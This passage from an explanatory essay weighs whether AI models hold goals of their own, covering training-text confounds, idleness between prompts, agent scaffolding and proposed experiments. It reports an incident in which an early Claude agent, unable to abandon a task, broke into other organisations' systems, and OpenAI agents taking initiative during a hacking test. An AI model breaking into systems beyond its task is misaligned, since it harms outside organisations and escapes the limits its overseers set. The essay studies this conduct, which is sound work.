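Human goals would be very hard to remove from the training text. A history of the wheat trade is full of people who want bread or profit, and a repair manual is written for readers who want a working car. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would keep the text but treat it as evidence about the people who wrote it. Developers could also train a system without human examples, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. But AlphaZero only plays board games, and a broader system trained this way would have its own confound, since its goals might come from the rewards.

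Researchers can more easily measure what later training adds to the effect of the text, because they can compare versions of a model trained on the same text. In the promise experiment, this comparison showed that later training made a large difference. It could not show how the same rewards would have affected a system that had never been trained on text about promises or examiners.

### Doing nothing between prompts

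Boudry is right that a broadly capable model would stay idle forever if nobody prompted it, but this idleness is not evidence for or against the implication claim. A language model is a calculation that takes some text and predicts what comes next, and no computer runs that calculation for a user between requests. During that time, a model with strong goals and a model with none would both do nothing, as would a person whose brain had stopped.

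The brain of the professor with auto-activation deficit, by contrast, was active while he sat in silence in front of his neurologist, so his failure to start a conversation was evidence about his motivation.

Developers can easily turn a model into an agent that can keep working without further prompts by adding a program that carries out the model's commands and feeds the results back to it. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The same model can therefore be idle or extremely persistent depending on the software around it, although each of those runs began with an instruction from a person.

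Agents' behaviour when they have time to spare is better evidence. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that its target was no longer accessible and tried to abandon the task, then tried seven more times later. When it could not stop, it broke into other organisations' systems in search of the answer, but it did not start a project unrelated to the exercise. This fits Drexler's view that AI applies its intelligence to the tasks people give it.

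Some of OpenAI's agents showed more initiative. According to METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, one agent with plenty of resources left thought it could do exploratory research, although it doubted that this would improve its own score. Another decided to work on something for its intellectual value and because it might help a peer. But these agents were acting during a hacking test, while hundreds of others posted requests and ideas, so their surroundings may have prompted much of what they did.

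A cleaner experiment would leave a capable model running for days with useful tools, no task and nobody to talk to. If the model kept returning to the same project across many separate runs, regardless of the opening prompt, that would be good evidence that it had a goal of its own. If it only asked for instructions or did whatever the prompt suggested, the implication claim would be harder to defend, because the software would no longer be preventing the model from starting something.
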